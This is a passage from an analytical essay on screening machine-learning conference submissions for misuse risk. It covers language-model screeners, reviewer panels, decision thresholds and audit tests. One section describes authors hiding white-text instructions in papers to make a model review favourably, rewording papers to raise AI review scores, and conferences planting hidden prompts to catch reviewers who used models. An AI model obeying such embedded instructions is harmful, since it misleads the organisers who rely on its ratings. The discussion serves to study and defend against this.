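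The difference between the two models is a bigger worry than the noise within each. On the same 1,000 papers, GPT-4.1's average score was six times the other model's. Much of the gap may come from scores of 1, which the rubric reserves for distant or speculative signals, so the averages don't show how many papers each model would flag. Still, an organiser who changed models between conferences and kept the cut-off at 3 could flag a very different set of papers.

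### A system built for ethics review

*Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did compare models with experts, though on a different question. Its system helps committees review research on people. It stores rules extracted from regulations, each stating who must do what and under which conditions. For each application, it selects every rule that might apply and finds up to five passages relevant to each rule. A model then decides whether the project complies. The researchers tested the system on 100 real applications in which experts had marked the violations.

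| Method | Share of violations found | Share of reported violations that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 15% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 with Mirror's rules and passages | 63% | 68% |
| Mirror's own model with the same rules and passages | 94% | 76% |

GPT-4.1 did much better when it had specific rules and the text to check them against. Mirror's own model is much smaller, but the researchers trained it on 41,000 questions and answers about research ethics. A general prompt such as "does this paper raise ethical concerns?" apparently works poorly with models, as it did with human reviewers.

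I doubt that the 94 per cent would carry over to misuse. A regulation can require a consent form, which is either there or not, but no regulation sets out how little audio a published voice-cloning model is allowed to need. Most of the applications were also fairly standard life-science studies.

Mirror has a second mode for harder cases, in which several copies of a model play the members of a committee and question a simulated project leader. The researchers tested it on ten invented proposals. For one, a study of a hereditary disease within families, it pointed out that genetic tests could reveal that a child was not related to one of the parents. GPT-4.1 and another general model missed this. Anticipating such a problem takes the same kind of foresight as anticipating misuse. However, the paper describes only two of the ten cases, and the experts gave comments but no scores, so the evidence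 is anecdotal.

There is even less evidence on ML papers. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) used language models, without human raters, to judge misuse risks connected with 51 language-technology papers, and concluded that models are not yet fair or reliable judges.

### Models as general reviewers

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence has tried models as reviewers on a much larger scale. For its 2026 meeting, it gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The reviews contained no scores. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance,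 but not ethics. The organisers' final check for ethical concerns covered the AI's reviews, not the papers.

In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher, on a scale from −2 to 2, than human ones for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues. About 49 per cent of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI review had missed something that a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have answered more often. Overemphasising minor issues would seriously weaken a misuse screen, since most submissions raise at most a minor misuse concern.

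In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) tested whether a model's scores could replace reviewers' scores. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rate all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions from 1 to 10 using only the title and abstract. They then compared the papers the model scored 6 or more with those that averaged 6 or more from human reviewers. Agreement was close to chance (kappa = 0.004) because the model gave nearly every paper a 6 or more, including all but 0.5 per cent of those that reviewers had scored below 6.

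Huang and Zhou then moved the model's cut-off until it rejected 59.5 per cent of papers, the same share as the reviewers had. Kappa rose to 0.11, the best result of any method they tried on the full set, including head-to-head comparisons between papers. A single human reviewer reached 0.34 against the average of the others. Moving the cut-off worked because the researchers knew the right share to reject, but nobody knows what share of submissions is dangerous.

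Newer models do better in at least some tests. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that GPT-5's scores for 50 ICLR 2026 papers had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, although GPT-5's scores averaged 6.8 and the human scores averaged 4.3. Two other recent models, Llama 4 and Qwen3, showed no significant correlation. GPT-5 also raised 46 per cent of the concerns that the researchers classed as essential and 12 per cent of the minor ones. The researchers' prompts included the question about ethics flags, but none of their four measures compares the models' answers with human flags.

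The randomised experiment at ICML 2026 compared two rules for human reviewers. One banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Kim and colleagues found almost no effect on decisions, with 27.0 per cent of papers accepted under the ban and 26.5 per cent under the looser rule. The outcomes did not include ethics flags. NeurIPS is running its own experiment in 2026 and records every exchange between reviewers and the model. Its announced plan doesn't mention ethics flags either, but the records could show whether reviewers ask the model about misuse.

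None of these tests used the models available to conferences in December 2026, so the figures probably understate how well a screen would now work. The improvement is likely to be largest for factual questions, such as whether the released code runs on a laptop, and is harder to guess for forecasts of what fraudsters will do.

### Reasons to use a model as a first screen

The best argument for screening with a language model is that it can rate every paper. Human reviewers each see about five, too few to tell a strict reviewer from a lenient one. If a single version of a model rates all 20,000 submissions, it may be too strict or too lenient, but it will be equally strict with every author.

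Repeated screening is also cheap. At the AAAI price of less than a dollar per paper, screening all of ICML 2026 would cost under $25,000. The organiser could run the rubric several times and send any paper with unstable answers to a person. They could change one detail, such as the authors' country, and see whether the rating differs, which they can't do with a reviewer who remembers the paper. A model can be used to rescore papers when the rules change. The US government replaced its DURC rules two months after the bioRxiv study appeared, and the researchers could rescore all 1,000 abstracts with a new prompt.

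A language model can also read material that reviewers skip. AAAI's system ran Python code to check calculations and searched the web for earlier work. With similar tools, a misuse screen could open the supplementary files, note whether the authors released their model, and look up how much audio existing voice-cloning services need. A screen of titles and abstracts, like the one for bioRxiv, would miss this information.

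A third use is to check human judgements. *CARF* (2026) describes a project in which one expert sorted each medical abstract, and a model then sorted the same abstracts without seeing the experts' answers. The model disagreed with the experts on 11 of 14 articles that they were known to have mislabelled. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten, and the figure doesn't count the times the model disagreed with a correct label. Still, it makes sense for a chair to look at a paper that a model rates as dangerous and no reviewer has flagged.

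Researchers who use models to choose papers for literature reviews have the most practice with this kind of sorting. According to *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), models do about as well as people without expertise in the subject and save a lot of work. Their performance depends heavily on how clearly the researchers write the criteria, and the earlier studies don't recommend replacing people entirely.

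### Shared errors

Adding more models helps less than adding more people. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers' scores for 60 ICLR 2026 papers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Averaging three such models would give a reliability of 0.74 under the Spearman-Brown formula, above the usual threshold of 0.67, but would raise the correlation with human scores only to 0.18. Even an unlimited number of models would not raise it past 0.21.

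The correlation of 0.15 is far below the 0.62 for GPT-5, but the prompts differed, and neither figure is precise with only 50 or 60 papers. Human scores are also noisy, so a low correlation with them doesn't prove that the models are wrong. It does show that a model's agreement with other models is a poor guide to its agreement with people.

Some shared errors could affect misuse screening in particular. In a simulation, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that models favoured papers written by models and marked down some human work on the limitations of existing methods. A misuse screen might similarly flag papers by security researchers who describe an attack to warn people about it, because their abstracts mention harm more often than those of the people who build the tools.

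Comparing the screen with human ratings may not reveal these errors, because many reviewers now use models too. In a survey after ICML 2026, 22.5 per cent of reviewers who were banned from using models admitted using one. Software that detects AI-written text classed only about half of a sample of reviews written under the ban as fully human. If an organiser tested a model against ratings like these, some of the agreement might come from reviewers having used a similar model.

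### Text written to influence the model

Authors have a reason to want a low misuse rating. Baumann and colleagues showed that it takes little effort to raise AI review scores. They gave a model a paper's source text and its AI review, and had it rewrite the paper without any new experiments. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. This practice, which they call paper laundering, breaks no conference rule because authors may use models to improve their writing.

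Laundering a paper's wording could work just as well on a misuse screen. An author could replace "voice cloning" with "speaker adaptation", drop the sentence about imitating strangers and add a paragraph on responsible use. Authors could also test a new version before submitting it if they had access to the same model and could guess at the prompt. They already get quick private feedback on quality. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors a Google tool that commented on about 4,500 papers, each within about half an hour. Keeping the misuse prompt secret would make such testing harder, but it would also prevent honest authors from seeing what the conference was looking for.

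Authors can also use the cruder method of hiding instructions in a paper, such as white text on a white page telling the model to give a favourable review. ICLR 2026 treats this as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), and an organiser can defeat it by having the model read images of the pages. Conferences have used the same trick on their own reviewers. ICML put invisible instructions in its copies of papers under its ban on reviewing with language models, so that a model's output would include two particular phrases. This caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 of their submissions. Some NeurIPS reviewers objected to similar traps, and one called them an assumption of bad faith, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. An organiser who sets such traps should at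 least give the screening model a clean copy.

Checking the code is a better defence than checking the prose. Rewording the abstract doesn't change how much audio the released model needs.

### Confidentiality and conference rules

Submissions are confidential, and the papers that most need screening are the ones that could do the most harm if they leaked. ICML's looser rule let reviewers upload papers only to tools that don't train on them and limit how long they keep data. When NeurIPS offered authors Google's feedback tool in 2026, it similarly promised that submissions would not be used for training, and it did not share the feedback with reviewers.

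A conference could avoid the problem by running a downloadable model, such as GPT-OSS, on its own computers. In the bioRxiv study, however, GPT-OSS's average score was a sixth of GPT-4.1's, and nobody checked which model's scores were closer to the experts'. Commercial models also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI donated the computing credits for AAAI's reviews, and if it did the same for a misuse screen, its model would rate papers about attacks on OpenAI's own models.

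Most conference rules on language models concern what individual reviewers may do, so they may not cover screening by organisers. In May 2026, 32 of 63 leading AI and language-technology conferences allowed reviewers some use of models, 13 banned it and 17 had no policy, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. AAAI was the only one that ran its own AI reviews. Baumann and colleagues note that ICLR 2026 used models to screen papers before review, and that conferences rarely disclose such automation.

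Authors might well object if they found out that a model had screened their papers. For 29 per cent of main-track papers at ICML 2026, authors insisted on reviewers who would not use a model at all. In the ICML survey, 22 per cent of reviewers and chairs wanted a trial of clearly labelled AI reviews to cover every submission, and 32 per cent wanted authors to choose. Letting authors choose is reasonable for feedback on quality, but it would defeat the purpose of screening for misuse, because the authors with most to hide could decline.

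## Turning ratings into a decision

The organiser has to turn misuse ratings into a decision about the paper, whether the ratings come from reviewers, specialists or a language model. The organiser chooses how to combine the ratings, whether the raters should talk to each other, how much danger justifies acting and what action to take. Any of these choices can change what happens to a paper even when every rating stays the same.

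### Averages, highest ratings and votes

Suppose three reviewers rate each paper's misuse potential from 1 to 4, and the conference treats a rating of 3 or more as a vote to act.

| Paper | Ratings | Average | Highest | Votes to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning | 1, 1, 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Image compression | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Crowd tracking | 3, 3, 1 | 2.3 | 3 | 2 of 3 |

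Averaging hides one reviewer's alarm about the voice-cloning paper, as in the earlier example, and a majority vote would also let the paper through. The paper comes first only if the organiser uses the highest rating, but then the strictest reviewer always decides the result. Papers with more reviewers would also be more likely to be wrongly flagged, because each extra reviewer could raise a false alarm.

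The rules differ most when dangerous papers are rare. In the earlier example, 200 of 20,000 submissions are hazardous. Suppose each of three reviewers would give a high rating to 60 per cent of the hazardous papers and 3 per cent of the harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Act if | Hazardous papers caught | Harmless papers caught | Share of caught papers that are hazardous |
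|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer rates it high | 187 | 1,729 | 10% |
| At least two do | 130 | 52 | 71% |
| All three do | 43 | 1 | 99% |

Requiring two high ratings looks excellent only if we assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. But a harmless paper on face recognition that alarms one reviewer will probably alarm another. The rule also needs reviewers who are good at spotting danger. If each reviewer caught only a third of the 200 hazardous papers, requiring two high ratings would identify 52 of them, while requiring one would identify 141.

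It makes sense to use the highest rating to decide which papers get a second look, and to require more agreement before doing anything that affects the authors. At five minutes per paper, chairs would need about 160 hours to check the 1,916 papers that at least one reviewer rated high. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency has a similar process, in which the program chairs examine each flagged paper to confirm the concern, may assign more reviewers who know the area, and use their assessments to guide the final decision (FAccT, 2026).

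### Who sits on the panel

A panel can consider an objection only if one of its members raises it. In the iGEM study, 2 of 8 experts wanted to stop the insect project and 1 of 8 wanted to stop the psilocybin project. Greene and colleagues calculated how often a random panel of five, the smallest that the DURC rules allowed, would include nobody with that view. This would happen $(1 - 2/8)^5$, or 24 per cent, of the time for the insect project and $(1 - 1/8)^5$, or 51 per cent, of the time for the psilocybin project.

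| Panel size | No objector if 2 in 8 experts object | No objector if 1 in 8 experts object |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 77% |
| 3 | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | 24% | 51% |
| 11 | 4% | 23% |

NeurIPS and ICML assign two ethics reviewers to a paper. If a quarter of specialists would object to the paper, then more often than not neither reviewer would.

These shares come from only eight people per project. If 2 of 8 experts object, the true share among all experts could be from about 3 to 65 per cent. Nobody knows whether the objectors were right. Greene and colleagues argue that a view held by more than a tenth of experts should probably be considered when a mistake could have serious consequences. They add that a panel that starts out in agreement tends to become more certain as it talks, so its members are unlikely to raise the objection later. This would fit anecdotal reports that institutions' DURC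 committees approve nearly everything they review.

A conference can avoid much of this problem by putting the reviewer who raised the concern on the panel, rather than choosing every member at random. The others will then at least hear the argument. But the organiser shouldn't count that reviewer's vote as evidence of how common the concern is, because they were picked for having it.

### What happens when panels talk

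Conferences and funding agencies often rely on discussion to settle disagreements between reviewers. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of discussion by recreating NIH grant review meetings. They divided 42 experienced reviewers into four panels and gave the panels overlapping sets from a pool of 25 cancer research applications. In each panel, three reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 before the meeting. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each, and every member gave a final score. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

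| | Before discussion | After discussion, the three reviewers | After discussion, the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Agreement within each panel rose from almost none to a respectable level, but the panels came to disagree more with one another. One application received final scores of 20, 29 and 50 from three panels, on a scale from 10 to 90, and the fourth panel dropped it without discussion.

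The fall in agreement between panels is less certain than the rise within them. It is based on the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, and alpha tends to be low when all the applications are fairly good. But the gap between panels' average scores for those applications also widened, from 0.71 to 1.31 points (p = 0.051).

Pier and colleagues filmed the meetings and found 71 moments when reviewers explained or challenged a score. In one, a panellist told a reviewer that his summary sounded like a 5, not the 4 he had given. The reviewer listed the application's strengths and agreed that he meant the 4 as encouragement. Everyone in the room now shared an idea of what a 4 could mean, but the other panels never heard it. One misuse panel could decide that only papers with working code deserve a 4, while another gives a 4 to any paper involving faces.

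Other studies of grant review also give little reason to expect discussion to make final scores more reliable. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two panels of randomly assigned reviewers assessed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability. Discussion may also change few outcomes. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line.

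Greene and colleagues are more hopeful about misuse ratings, and expect groups to vary less than individuals because members can pool their knowledge. Whether groups do vary less probably depends on what the reviewers disagree about. Panels with a member who knows that fraudsters can already buy a service that clones a voice from a short clip should all move in the same direction. But if members disagree about how bad it is to lose one's savings, each panel may settle on its own answer.

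### Rating in private first

Greene and colleagues recommend that members first think alone, then each share their initial view in full before discussing. This brings out more of what the members know and makes it harder for a confident or senior person to set the starting point for the discussion.

In the NIH procedure, the three assigned reviewers announce their scores before the discussion and their final scores after it. The other members then score in private, but they are expected to stay between the lowest and highest of the three, and anyone who doesn't must tell the panel. A misuse panel should leave out this rule, because a member who alone has spotted a danger would have to disclose their disagreement.

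The Delphi method, which the survey of bioweapons experts used, doesn't require a meeting. Members send a chair their ratings and reasons, the chair circulates them without names, and everyone rates again. After two or three rounds, the chair reports the median rating and how much the ratings still differ. Members feel less pressure to defer because the ratings are anonymous, and they can take part from different time zones.

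Delphi members may still move their ratings towards the group's just because others disagree with them, as many of the medical school faculty did after seeing invented scores. A chair could reduce this by circulating only the reasons in the first round. Members would then learn that someone had turned off the voice model's watermark, but not that four of the five had rated the paper harmless.

### How much danger justifies acting

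Suppose a conference is deciding whether to make the authors withhold their code. Let $p$ be the probability that publishing it would lead to serious harm. If the conference restricts a harmless paper, it pays the cost of a wrong restriction, $C_w$, which includes lost research and unfairness to the authors. If it lets a harmful paper through, it pays the cost of a miss, $C_m$. The expected cost of publishing is $p\,C_m$ and the expected cost of restricting is $(1-p)\,C_w$, so restricting is better when

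$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong restriction, the threshold for restricting a paper is a 1 / 21 chance of harm, or about 5 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, publishing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and restricting has an expected loss of 0.9. At a 2 per cent chance, the expected losses are 0.4 for publishing and 0.98 for restricting. A conference that weighs the two errors this way would rightly restrict many papers that would never have hurt anyone.

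Harsher actions need a higher threshold. If rejecting a harmless paper is five times as bad as withholding its code, and rejection prevents no more harm than withholding code, the ratio becomes 5:20 and the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

The probability to compare with the 5 per cent threshold is the chance that a paper leads to serious harm, not the chance that it deserves attention. In the earlier example of flagging, about 17 per cent of flagged papers were hazardous enough to need a closer look. If only one in ten of those hazardous papers would lead to serious harm, a flagged paper has about a 1.7 per cent chance of doing so, which is below the threshold.

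Reviewers can't estimate such probabilities precisely, and this matters most near the threshold. Suppose their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, so that they often put a true 6 per cent at 2 or 18 per cent. The table shows how often they would restrict a paper at the 5 per cent threshold. Each panel combines three independent estimates.

| True chance of harm | Better decision | One reviewer restricts | A panel of three restricts | Two panels disagree |
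|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Publish | 15% | 3% | 7% |
| 3% | Publish | 34% | 23% | 36% |
| 6% | Restrict | 58% | 64% | 46% |
| 15% | Restrict | 85% | 96% | 7% |

For a paper at 6 per cent, the outcome is close to a coin toss. The wrong decision adds little expected loss, because the expected loss is 1.2 from publishing and 0.94 from restricting. So inconsistent decisions near the threshold do little damage to the public, but they are unfair to authors whose paper is restricted while a similar one is published. Mistakes shared across panels would be worse, since every panel could then wrongly publish the paper at 15 per cent.

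People also disagree about how much worse a miss is than a wrong restriction. A reviewer who thinks it is 100 times as bad would act at 1 per cent, and one who thinks it is four times as bad would wait for 20 per cent. Greene and colleagues suggest setting a common threshold, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with a conservative level of risk that nearly everyone would accept. They concede that misuse is much harder to model than a reactor accident. They also suggest making precautions less burdensome. This lowers $C_w$ and therefore the threshold, and reviewers who disagree about the danger can more easily agree to take the precaution.

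### Papers that are already public

The formula assumes that a restriction prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share $e$, the threshold becomes $C_w / (C_w + e\,C_m)$. With a 1:20 ratio, the threshold is 9 per cent if a restriction prevents half the harm and 33 per cent if it prevents a tenth. If a restriction prevents none of the harm, the conference should never restrict.

Many conference papers are near the bottom of that range because their authors posted them as preprints before review, as happened with 38 per cent of the ICLR 2026 submissions that reached a decision. Biologists have faced a milder version of this problem. A 2004 report quoted in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) warned that scientists may have shared much of their work in talks and with colleagues before they submit a manuscript. The National Academies concluded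 that stepping in early is likely to work better than acting at publication.

A conference can still influence whether authors release what they have so far withheld. A preprint on voice cloning may describe the method without including the trained model, which a fraudster who can't train one would need. Rejecting the paper would give up this influence, since the authors would have no reason to withhold the model.

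A conference that is more lenient with papers that are already public gives authors a reason to post early. An author who expects a high misuse rating could put everything online the week before the deadline and then argue that restricting the paper is pointless. To prevent this, the conference would need rules on what authors may release before they submit, and it could enforce them only against people who want to publish there.

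### What conferences have done

Organisers have rarely done more than advise authors. At NeurIPS 2021, ethics reviewers mostly asked authors to discuss a problem in the paper, and sometimes to run more experiments, change datasets or limit access to data and code. The ethics chairs and program chairs took over the few serious cases.

| Conference | Flagged papers | Serious cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
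| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 9 | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected |
| NAACL 2021 | 113 | 7 | All accepted on conditions, 1 later rejected |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 | 4 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 | All accepted on conditions |

The NAACL row counts flagged papers after the chairs had removed the unexplained flags. Overall, about 4 per cent of flagged papers became serious cases. Bengio and colleagues report that NeurIPS eventually accepted all eight papers it had accepted conditionally, and that it rejected a paper in the datasets track partly on ethical grounds. Luccioni and colleagues left the decision on their four severe cases to the track chairs and don't report the outcomes. ICLR (2023) described its conditional acceptances as an experiment for sound papers that were unclear about some ethical point.

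In 2021, 14 of the 15 papers that NeurIPS and NAACL accepted on conditions appeared at the conferences. Authors will evidently do a lot to keep an acceptance, though some of the conditions may have been easy to meet. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), most of its conditions concerned the treatment of people in the studies, approval by an ethics board, and websites' terms of service. Authors can often meet such conditions by supplying a document, but it may be impossible to make a voice-cloning model useless to fraudsters while keeping it useful to patients.

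Time was also a factor in the one NeurIPS rejection, because the chairs thought the necessary changes were too difficult to make before the final version was due. A journal could have waited for the changes and might have accepted the paper conditionally.

### The bird flu papers

The best-documented case of a panel reversing itself on misuse comes from influenza research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers showed how mutations could let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The editors recognised the danger and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, for an opinion. The board has up to 25 voting members from fields including microbiology, public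 health, security and law enforcement.

In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government then asked both journals to leave out those details, a request that CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. Officials promised to find a way to send the full details to scientists who needed them.

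At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, the authors presented more data and clarified their findings. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries then called for full publication. The authors revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. It questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and received a classified security briefing.

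NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes. The majority thought Fouchier's mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both very deadly and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they did, and that someone could misuse the paper almost immediately. The two sides also disagreed about how soon the work would help health officials watch for dangerous strains.

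All 18 voters had read the same paper, met its authors and heard the same briefing, but they disagreed about what the virus could do. If a random panel of five of them had decided by majority, with each member voting as they did on the full board, it would have opposed publication about 18 per cent of the time.

The reversal doesn't by itself show that the board was unreliable, because the papers, the evidence and the options had all changed. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that withholding details turned out to be unworkable, since there was no good international system for passing them to the right people and no agency would take on the job. In terms of the threshold rule, the new evidence had lowered the estimated chance of harm, and the lack of a system had increased the downside of a restriction.

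One board member saw less respectable motives. In a letter leaked to the press and quoted in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014), the member complained of a bias towards finding "how to get us out of this difficult situation". NIH director Francis Collins announced in April that the government accepted the board's advice (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012). Both papers came out after revision.

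### Gate or advice

People who think review should be able to stop a paper can cite a 2003 statement by 32 journal editors, mostly American. The editors said that some information is too useful to terrorists to publish, and that an editor may sometimes have to change or refuse a paper whose likely harm outweighs its benefit. Authors can ignore advice, and those who care least about misuse are the most likely to. Publication also spreads a method further than a preprint does, and gives it the approval of experts.

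Two years later, the editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, took the opposite view in the journal. He wrote that officials may offer advice and deserve a careful hearing, but can't order a journal not to publish a paper merely because they find it sensitive. If a paper is too dangerous to publish, he argued, the government should classify it. Kennedy was writing about governments, and a conference has every right to reject a paper. But his argument that secrecy needs a formal process with clear authority also applies when the decision rests on ratings from three volunteer reviewers.

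ML conferences tend to use ethics review to advise authors rather than to reject papers. Bengio and colleagues described its aim as "educational, not prohibitive", and NeurIPS still reserves rejection on ethical grounds for gross violations. NAACL's program chairs concluded that a conference committee is the wrong body to judge whether research is ethical, that it acts too late, and that universities' ethics boards should do most of the reviewing before submission. But those boards mainly protect study participants. A voice-cloning project that treated its volunteers well could easily pass their review and still help fraudsters.

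Journals that do screen papers for misuse risk hardly ever block them. Rappert found that the American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review, and that the publisher of *Nature* identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. Dangerous papers may be extremely rare, or editors may seldom recognise them. Rappert suggests a third explanation, that editors assume a paper's benefits and demand proof of its risks. Under the threshold rule, that amounts to giving far too little weight to the harm of missing a dangerous paper.

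The disagreement matters less if the conference can hold something back and release it later. In 2013, researchers in California described what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antidote was known. Tests later showed that existing antitoxins worked against it, so the precaution was unnecessary, but the researchers had already published the discovery and could still decide what to do with the sequence. Similarly, if a conference asked authors to hold back a trained model for six months while banks tested their voice checks against it, and the rating proved wrong, the authors would lose six months.

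## Measuring whether the process works

A conference that makes authors withhold a voice-cloning model for six months burdens them, so it ought to know how often its ratings are wrong. Organisers can test the process in several ways, but they can't infer the error rate from the number of flags or a lack of complaints.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sets of raters judge the same papers | How far a result depends on who was assigned | Mistakes that both sets make |
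| Raters receive planted papers whose hazard is settled | Missed dangers and false alarms | New kinds of hazard |
| The same person rates a paper twice, months apart | How much one person's view shifts | Whether either rating was right |
| Ordinary reviewers, specialists and rubric users judge the same papers | Whether expertise or a form changes the ratings | Which group is right, unless some answers are known |

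### Two sets of raters

In the duplicate reviews at NeurIPS 2021, the two sets of committees had only three ethics flags in common, too few to estimate their agreement precisely. The 95 per cent Poisson interval for the average number of shared flags runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Each set of committees flagged about 22 papers, so the true overlap could be anywhere from about 3 to 39 per cent. Kappa was 0.11 in the data, but could be almost 0 or as high as 0.37. At the low end, the flags agree hardly more than chance, and at the high end they are about as consistent as the conference's acceptance decisions.

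Duplicating more papers would narrow the range only slowly. To estimate the overlap to within 30 per cent of its value, an organiser would need about 43 shared flags, calculated as (1.96 / 0.3)². At the 2021 rate, that would take about 12,600 duplicated papers, more than the 9,122 submitted to the whole conference. Duplicating a tenth of the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would have produced about seven shared flags and a range of 5 to 26 per cent.

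Duplicating a tenth of submissions in 2021 also added about 10 per cent to the committee's workload, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues. Some authors told the chairs they would reply in detail only for the copy with the higher scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on that copy, and the conference accepted only two of those papers. A misuse experiment can avoid this problem by collecting ratings before the authors reply.

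In 2021 the conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it and the chairs found no fatal flaw, which added 92 papers to the programme. That rule gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Misuse ratings need a different rule, because it would be irresponsible to ignore a serious danger that only one set of raters noticed. Chairs would have to look at any such paper once all the ratings were in.

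### Planted papers

Duplicate reviews can't reveal a danger that everyone misses. To detect such misses, the organiser needs papers whose misuse potential is already known. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran a similar test in an American hospital, slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 healthy ones into its routine work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted. They missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

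All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in routine work, so those cancers were visible to people who expected to find some. The radiologists knew that the second reading was a study, which may explain part of the gap. But people also miss more targets in laboratory searches when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

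An organiser who tests reviewers on a pile full of dangerous papers will overestimate how well they spot them. Planted papers should arrive one at a time among a reviewer's normal assignments. Planting extra hazardous papers to keep reviewers alert may also increase false alarms. In a simulated breast screening in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people found more targets when fake positive cases were added, but false alarms nearly tripled in one of the experiments.

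Finding suitable papers is harder. Evans and colleagues could use biopsies, but no comparable test exists for misuse potential. The nearest thing is a paper on an attack that the maker of the target system later confirmed and fixed, rewritten so that reviewers don't recognise it. Another option is to make two versions of one paper, identical except that one releases the voice model with a watermark and the other without. Even without knowing exactly how dangerous either version is, we know that removing the watermark didn't make it safer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a similar design for scientific errors, with one clean copy of each paper and three altered copies containing subtle, clear or blatant mistakes. Reviews of the clean copy reveal false alarms.

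The planted hazards also have to be moderately difficult to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) began with errors so basic that the models found them immediately, so its designers deleted text from the papers to make the errors harder to find. People can miss even serious errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which 607 journal reviewers received papers with nine major errors added and found 2.6 on average. A test of misuse judgments might make a hazard harder to find by removing the sentence that mentions imitating strangers.

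Reviewers are volunteers, and some at NeurIPS resented hidden prompts in their papers. Evans and colleagues obtained radiologists' written consent in advance, and told them a case was planted if they tried to report it as abnormal. A conference could similarly tell reviewers when it recruits them that some papers will be tests.

### The same rater twice

When Wunder and colleagues had people repeat their security scores after nine months, 43 per cent of the ratings moved to a different severity band. A repeat test like this, combined with ratings of the same paper by different people, shows where disagreement comes from. Suppose two ratings of the same paper have a correlation of 0.6 when one person gives both and 0.2 when two people do. Then 20 per cent of the variance is common to all raters, 40 per cent comes from lasting differences between raters, including strictness, and 40 per cent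 changes from one occasion to the next. Clearer definitions might shrink the lasting differences, but only averaging or more careful reading will reduce the variation between occasions.

When reviewers rate the same paper twice, the gap between ratings must be long enough for them to forget their first answer. But the correct rating may change in that time. A voice-cloning paper that deserved a 4 in spring may deserve a 2 by winter if free tools can now do the same thing. Giving reviewers the same list of existing tools both times would limit this problem. Dropout could also skew the results. Wunder and colleagues contacted 115 people for the repeat test, and the 59 who responded may have been more conscientious than the rest.

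### A trial with three groups

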